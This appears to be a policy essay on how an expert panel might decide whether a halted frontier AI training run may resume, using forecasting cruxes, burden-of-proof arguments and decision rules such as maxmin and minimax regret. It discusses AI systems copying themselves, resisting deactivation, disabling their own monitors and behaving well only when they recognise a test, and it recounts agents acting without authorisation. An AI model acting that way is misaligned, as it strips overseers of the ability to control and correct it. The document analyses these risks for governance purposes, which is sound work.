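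A sceptic lists everything that would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If five things must all go wrong and each has a 30% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.24%. A concerned participant lists everything that would have to go right to avoid one. If four things must all go right and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 59%. None of the nine probabilities is extreme, yet the conclusions differ by a factor of more than 200. The panel could usefully ask each member to do the calculation both ways.

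Field's survey suggests that ignorance plays a larger part among AI researchers in general. Only 21% of the 111 respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. The Institute's sceptics, however, had spent weeks debating instrumental convergence and still doubted that it would happen. Teaching the concept to a panel would take little time and might change the mind of a member who had never heard of it, but probably not Blake's. Field also found that respondents fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't.

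*Why They Disagree*, a paper from December 2025, used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into claims about definitions, facts, causes and values. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about causes. Some thought that engineers could design safe behaviour into a complex system, and others that dangerous behaviour would emerge whatever the designers intended. The paper found no significant disagreement about values. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and the models may have misread some of them, but the result fits the Institute's conclusion that much of the gap comes from whether people expect advanced AI to develop dangerous goals.

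If that is right, the disagreement is about how AI systems work, and experiments could in principle reduce it. But the systems in dispute don't exist yet. Engineers can test whether today's models develop goals that nobody gave them, but a sceptic and a pessimist can still disagree about whether more capable models will behave the same way.

### The top crux in late 2026

The evidence so far suggests that the answer to the question about METR is yes, but does not settle it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would presumably have surprised the median sceptic of 2023, because OpenAI's agents acted outside the laboratory without authorisation.

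But one alarming incident does not settle the question, which requires evaluators to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, gather resources and successfully resist deactivation. In this incident, OpenAI was able to regain control. Before the attack, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems still lacked the abilities needed to cause a lasting loss of control. No evaluator seems to have announced all three conclusions by October 2026, and the question stays open until the end of 2030.

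The wording may cause trouble before then. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study, one reader asked what "evade being deactivated" required. It might be enough for surviving copies of a model to restart the ones that engineers had switched off, or the model might have to break into secure computing clusters and run across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic could accept that today's agents can do the easier version but deny that they are anywhere near the harder one.

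A positive finding would strongly support the concerned group's short-term judgement, since its median forecast was 25 times the sceptics'. It would do much less to settle the argument about catastrophe, because by their own forecasts the median sceptic would then put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant would still put it at 25%. Some of the concerned group thought a positive finding would be mildly good news, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

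None of the 22 participants seems to have published a revised estimate since the study ended. Outsiders couldn't easily match one to the original anyway, because the Institute gave everyone an alias. Anonymity probably made participants franker, but it also means nobody can hold them to what they said in 2023. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose a remedy in which opposed schools of thought would negotiate bets in advance and stake their reputations on the outcome. Public scorecards would encourage the losers to honour the bets. Members of an official panel would be easier to hold to such a bet than anonymous volunteers, because the government would already have published their names.

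### Agreement between AI 2027 and its critics

Opponents can also write down what they agree on, without running any tests. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

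That November, authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a much stronger form of general intelligence, and that if that arrived soon, it would not be normal at all. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, and that governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. Both sides supported transparency and outside audits.

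The statement identifies their disagreement quite precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that far superhuman AI will arrive suddenly, but they don't claim that a sudden arrival would be safe. A minister who had read only the two original essays might have thought the two sides disagreed about everything.

The statement is still only part of an adversarial collaboration. It sets out shared views, but neither side committed to a test whose result would oblige one of them to change its position. Liv Boeree tried something similar in front of an audience, in an "anti-debate" between Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball. After some ordinary debating, she had each of them make the best case for the other's view, attack their own and look for a synthesis. A panel could do this in an afternoon and would learn which members couldn't state the opposing case.

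### Whom to pair, and on what

The AI panel would get more from pairing Members E and F than from pairing Members A and I. E and F are the two members closest to the threshold, and a single test might lead them to vote the same way. For example, they could agree to have an independent team spend a month trying to get the model to disable its own monitors, and each could write down beforehand what the result would mean.

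| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that the model disables its monitors | 20% | 50% |
| Estimate if it does | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Today E would allow training to resume and F would not. After the test they would agree on whether to resume, whatever the result, because both estimates would be above 2% or both below it. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of 2.5 to 4, and neither would have to admit that the other had been right.

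Before the month began, E and F would need to agree on who is on the team, how much computing power it has, and whether a partial success counts. Otherwise F could dismiss a good result by saying the testers were amateurs, and E could dismiss a bad one by saying they cheated. The moderator should keep the signed predictions and publish them with the result. The test also has to finish before the halt on training expires, which rules out most questions of the kind the Institute's participants chose, because those had until 2030 to resolve.

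A panel might have to run several collaborations before it found one pair with a test this convenient. The Institute had 121 pairs and eight weeks, and the typical pair's best shared crux would have closed only a small part of the gap between them. A collaboration is more likely to produce a list of the points on which the members disagree, with each member's probability for each point. The list for A and Member I might show that they agree about how capable the next model will be and how often it will misbehave in tests, but differ a thousandfold on whether anyone could stop it afterwards. The minister would then know which research to fund, but she would still have to decide about the training run while A and Member I disagreed about it.

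## Deciding when the estimates stay apart

If work on cruxes doesn't change the nine estimates, the verdict may depend on which side has to prove its case. Suppose the panel treats a claim as proved only if it holds on every member's estimate. The objectors can't prove that resuming training is too dangerous, because A to E put the risk below the 2% threshold, and the developers can't prove that it is safe enough, because F to I put the risk above it. If the law allows training unless someone proves it too dangerous, training resumes. If the law forbids training until someone proves it safe enough, training stays halted, even though the estimates and the threshold are the same.

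### Who should have to prove what

A deadline can determine who carries the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, for example because it was understaffed, the developer could release the model without a completed evaluation.

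*Shifting the burden of proof*, a forum post from April 2023, objects to this kind of arrangement and argues that developers should have to supply evidence of safety, instead of evaluators having to find evidence of danger. There are good reasons for this. Developers know their models best, can afford the tests and receive much of the benefit, while many of the people at risk would benefit little. Evaluators may find no danger because they tested badly or because the model recognised the test. A mistaken halt is also less serious than a mistaken approval that leads to a million deaths, because a government can reverse the halt.

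*Affirmative safety* (2024) draws on fields such as nuclear safety and proposes that developers show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. They could do so with a safety case, which has four parts according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). For the halted training run, these might be:

- **Objective:** the risk of a million deaths within ten years is below 2%.
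- **Argument:** the model cannot get past its isolation and monitors.
- **Evidence:** outside testers tried for a month and failed to get it out.
- **Scope:** the case covers this model on this hardware, and a larger model needs a new one.

One argument for putting the burden of proof on the objectors is that nobody knows what would prove a large neural network safe, so a strict demand for proof could amount to a permanent ban. Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". A halt in one country might also hand the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.

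A halt could last a long time. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing the chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A longer halt raises the threshold for refusing. If a year's delay costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the threshold is 0.2%. Ten years of delay at the same annual cost raises it to 2%. Making developers prove safety is therefore easier to justify when the halt is short and they know what would end it.

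### The worst credible estimate

Some decision rules don't require the panel to agree on a probability. *Maxmin expected utility*, a 1989 paper by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, sets out the best-known one, for people who face several probabilities and can't say which is right. Under this rule, they calculate each option's expected value under every probability and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

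The panel can apply this rule using the 50-to-1 ratio of loss to gain on which its 2% threshold is based. If the gain from resuming is one unit, a member whose estimate is p values resuming at 1 − 50p units and staying halted at zero.

| Member | Estimate | Value of resuming | Regret if training resumes | Regret if it stays halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.01% | +0.995 | 0 | 0.995 |
| C, D | 0.1% | +0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
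| E | 1% | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F | 5% | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| G | 10% | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| H | 20% | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| Member I | 50% | −24 | 24 | 0 |

The lowest value of resuming is −24, so training stays halted.

The last two columns are for a different rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is how far the chosen option falls short of the better one if a given estimate is right. The panel picks the option with the smaller maximum regret. The maximum is 24 units for resuming and about one for staying halted, so the panel again keeps training halted.

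The two rules can disagree when the spread is narrower. Training resumes under the worst-case rule only if the highest estimate is below 2%, and under the regret rule if the average of the highest and lowest estimates is below 2%. If the highest estimate were 3% and A's were still 0.01%, the worst-case rule would keep training halted but the regret rule would let it resume. The regret rule gives the most optimistic member some influence, though not enough to change the verdict on this panel.

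Neither rule depends only on the worst outcome. A panel using a rule that did would have to forbid anything that could conceivably kill a million people.

The worst-case rule is also closely connected to the burden of proof. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) count one option as provably better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. They then add a default, which is that the decision-maker takes a certain option unless an uncertain one can be proved better. Given some technical conditions, the standard and the default together imply the worst-case rule. A government that makes developers prove safety to every panel member's satisfaction is therefore using that rule.

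The outcome of halting may not be certain, as the argument assumes. Suppose a member credibly estimated a 10% risk of catastrophe from a foreign developer taking the lead during the halt. The worst value of halting would then be −5, which is still better than −24, but both options would carry a risk of catastrophe. If a member rated the risk from halting higher than Member I rates the risk from training, the worst-case rule would favour resuming.

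### Who may count as credible

The rule gives enormous power to whoever has the highest estimate. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 26% of respondents put the risk from AI as a whole at 25% or more. A panel of nine drawn at random from all respondents would have a 93% chance of including at least one such person. Such a person's estimate for a single training run might be much lower, but even 3% would keep training halted.

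Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find the worst-case rule unreasonable, and mention applying it to a smaller set of probabilities. Someone then has to choose that set, and experts' credentials don't help much with the choice. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio signed a letter from 400 scientists calling for a body to set containment standards and make serious incidents public. LeCun declined to sign, saying that recent incidents pointed mainly to engineering errors rather than an existential risk.

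Excluding people with financial ties is difficult too. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties could bias an expert's risk estimate up or down, since the same donor may have invested in an AI company and funded research into the dangers of AI.

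The government can at least avoid judging members' credibility by their estimates. It could require each member to declare interests, set out the steps behind their number, and find one colleague who disagrees with the number but considers the reasoning defensible. On the nine-member panel, Member I's credentials don't affect the result, because without Member I the lowest value of resuming is H's −9 and training stays halted. The panel would have to disregard F, G, H and Member I before either rule allowed training to resume. Without those four estimates, which are the highest, the worst-case rule gives the same answer as a majority vote.

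### Asking about ignorance as well as risk

Member I's estimate of 50% could reflect strong evidence of danger or hardly any evidence at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a way to tell the two cases apart.

Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. The other three sides are unknown. One side in six definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Two sides definitely have no star, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Someone who judged from the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

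An expert on AI would similarly divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is everything except N, and probability is C/(C + N). Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers from G and Member I might look like this:

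| | C (Belief) | N | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10% | 90% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Member I | 1% | 1% | 98% | 99% | 50% |

Member I gives the higher probability but claims much less evidence of danger than Member G. If objectors must prove danger, the panel should compare Belief with the 2% threshold, and only G's Belief exceeds it. If developers must prove safety, the panel should compare Plausibility with the threshold instead, and neither member's is below it. The government still has to decide which side bears the burden of proof.

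Lohn shows that the sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250, if the worried group claimed much more ignorance. Nobody asked them how much ignorance they would claim, so this is only a possibility.

Combining the answers is harder. Suppose all nine members claim no ignorance. Dempster's rule discards contradictions between experts and rescales what remains, which gives a risk of about one in seven quintillion, the same absurd figure as the panel would get by multiplying the nine members' odds together. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance and, when applied to all nine at once, gives a Belief close to zero and a Plausibility of 66%. Both rules assume independent experts, and Lohn admits that the results can be strange. He recommends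 logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same evidence. The two extra questions are worth asking even if the panel never combines the answers.

### Two ways to agree on a verdict

Members at 3% and 30% would both answer "not safe enough". Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but their reasons are compatible because the verdict is correct if either of them is right. People can agree in this way across even wider gaps, as with the sceptics who called 1% a high risk. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes testing such agreement by asking whether a single shared belief could justify everyone's choice. Here, any probability above 2% would.

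People can also agree for reasons that contradict each other. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, and the others because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that their unanimous preference gives an outside funder no reason to build it.

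*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and calling it off at 0, so each must believe his chance of winning is above five in six, and no shared belief could justify both choices.

An AI panel could be unanimous in a way that is harder to detect. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that the model is able to cause one and that the safeguards fail to stop it. Two experts assess the risk:

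| | Model is able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail if it is | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Model researcher | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

Both experts vote "safe enough", and every kind of average gives 0.9%. That figure is correct if either expert is right about everything. But the engineer knows more about safeguards, and the researcher knows more about models. If the minister trusts each of them in their own field, the risk is 90% × 90%, or 81%. This pair would still pass the shared-belief test, because either expert's view would justify both votes. The panel therefore has to compare the experts' reasons as well.

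The panel can ask the researchers for a probability at each step toward a catastrophe. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tree of the ways AI could cause a disaster. People enter their own probabilities for each branch, see how much each assumption affects their total, and compare their answers with other people's.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that members may also agree only because each knows something the others don't. Suppose two testers each find a different flaw in the isolation system. Either flaw alone is harmless, but together they would let the model out. Each tester knows of only one flaw and honestly reports a low risk. This is another reason for members to exchange evidence before they give their final estimates.

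### "Not yet, and these results would change our answer"

A panel that refuses permission can also say what evidence would change its mind. Training stays halted for now, but the developers know what they have to show. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can prove safety.

AI companies have published conditions that work in the opposite direction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has suitable protections. A recent delay at Anthropic is closer to "not yet". On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its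 progress on security by January, so the decision rests with the company that wants to train the model.

An official panel should name the test, the testers, the pass mark and the date. It might write: "Training may resume if an independent team with full access spends a month trying to make the model disable its monitors and fails. The team must report by 1 March. If the model disables its monitors, the halt continues and the panel votes again in June."

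Members who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may still agree on how much testing they want. Suppose each clean result again divides everyone's odds by six.

| Independent clean results | Members who answer "safe enough" | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50% |
| One | 7 | 14% |
| Two | 8 | 2.7% |
| Three | 9 | 0.5% |

Three independent clean results would satisfy even the worst-case rule. In practice, independence would be hard to achieve, since repeating one test on one model adds little. Member I might also expect a dangerous model to behave well whenever it recognises a test. A clean result would then be just as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one, so it shouldn't change Member I's estimate. Members need to raise such objections before the panel chooses the tests.

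### Combining the methods

The four methods can fit into one procedure, because each does a different job. A twelve-week version might look like this:

1. Before appointing anyone, the government publishes the threshold, the loss ratio behind it, the default, the voting rule and the tests of credibility.
2. In weeks 1 and 2, the organisers define the event. MIT asked its experts to consider ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, but this panel needs only deaths.
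3. In weeks 3 and 4, members exchange evidence and privately give a low, a high and a best estimate, a probability for each step, and answers to Lohn's two questions.
4. In weeks 5 to 10, the members furthest apart write down where their reasoning diverges and what would change their minds. Those closest to the threshold agree on a test, and an independent team runs it.
5. In week 11, members give final estimates in private, and the secretary counts how many are below the threshold.
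6. In week 12, the panel publishes the verdict, all nine estimates, signed dissents, the results that would change the verdict, and the date on which it expires.

The panel uses consensus drafting in the second and third steps, where members have to agree on definitions and facts, but not for the verdict.

The nine members would start out five to four in favour of resuming training. Suppose E and F test whether the model disables its own monitors, and nobody else changes their estimate. If the model fails to disable them, F joins the majority and the vote is six to three to resume. If it succeeds, E changes sides and the vote is five to four to stay halted. Under the worst-case rule, training would stay halted after either result.

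A majority can impose a risk that one qualified member puts at 50%, while the worst-case rule lets that member prolong the halt indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to keep training halted while the test runs, then decide by majority vote.

#### Delay

Twelve weeks is optimistic, because the three rounds of the MIT study alone took about that long. Delay also helps whichever side the default favours. If training stays halted until the panel votes, objectors can keep asking for more tests, and if the halt expires on a fixed date, developers can drag out the negotiations. The panel should therefore vote on schedule with whatever evidence it has.

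The test can be worth the wait even for a member who would allow training today. With a gain of $100 billion and a possible loss of $5 trillion, E expects resuming now to be worth $50 billion. She gives the model a 20% chance of disabling its monitors, in which case she would refuse permission and avoid an expected loss of $70 billion. To her, the test is worth 20% of $70 billion, or $14 billion, and she should support it if the delay costs less than that.

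#### Strategic estimates

Members have little reason to exaggerate when the panel counts only which side of 2% each estimate falls on, but a member who wants training halted could still demand a test that no model could pass. Under the averaging rule for cruxes, a member who says no possible result would lower their estimate must also accept that no result should raise it. The panel can also keep the first estimates sealed until publication, so readers can see who changed their estimate after learning how close the vote was.

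#### Evidence that ages within months

At the pace the UN panel cites, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow by between a third and 60% during the twelve weeks. A halt would slow this growth, but only for the developers it covers and the work it forbids. Anthropic's delay, for example, does not stop its smaller-scale internal research, according to UA.News.

The verdict should therefore expire after perhaps three months, or immediately after a serious incident. If members wrote down in the fourth step what they would believe after a particular test result, the secretary can recount the votes on the day the result arrives. This works only for events the panel asked about in advance. Few panels would have asked what members would conclude if 700 AI agents joined an attack on an outside company, so members would have to meet again after an incident like that.
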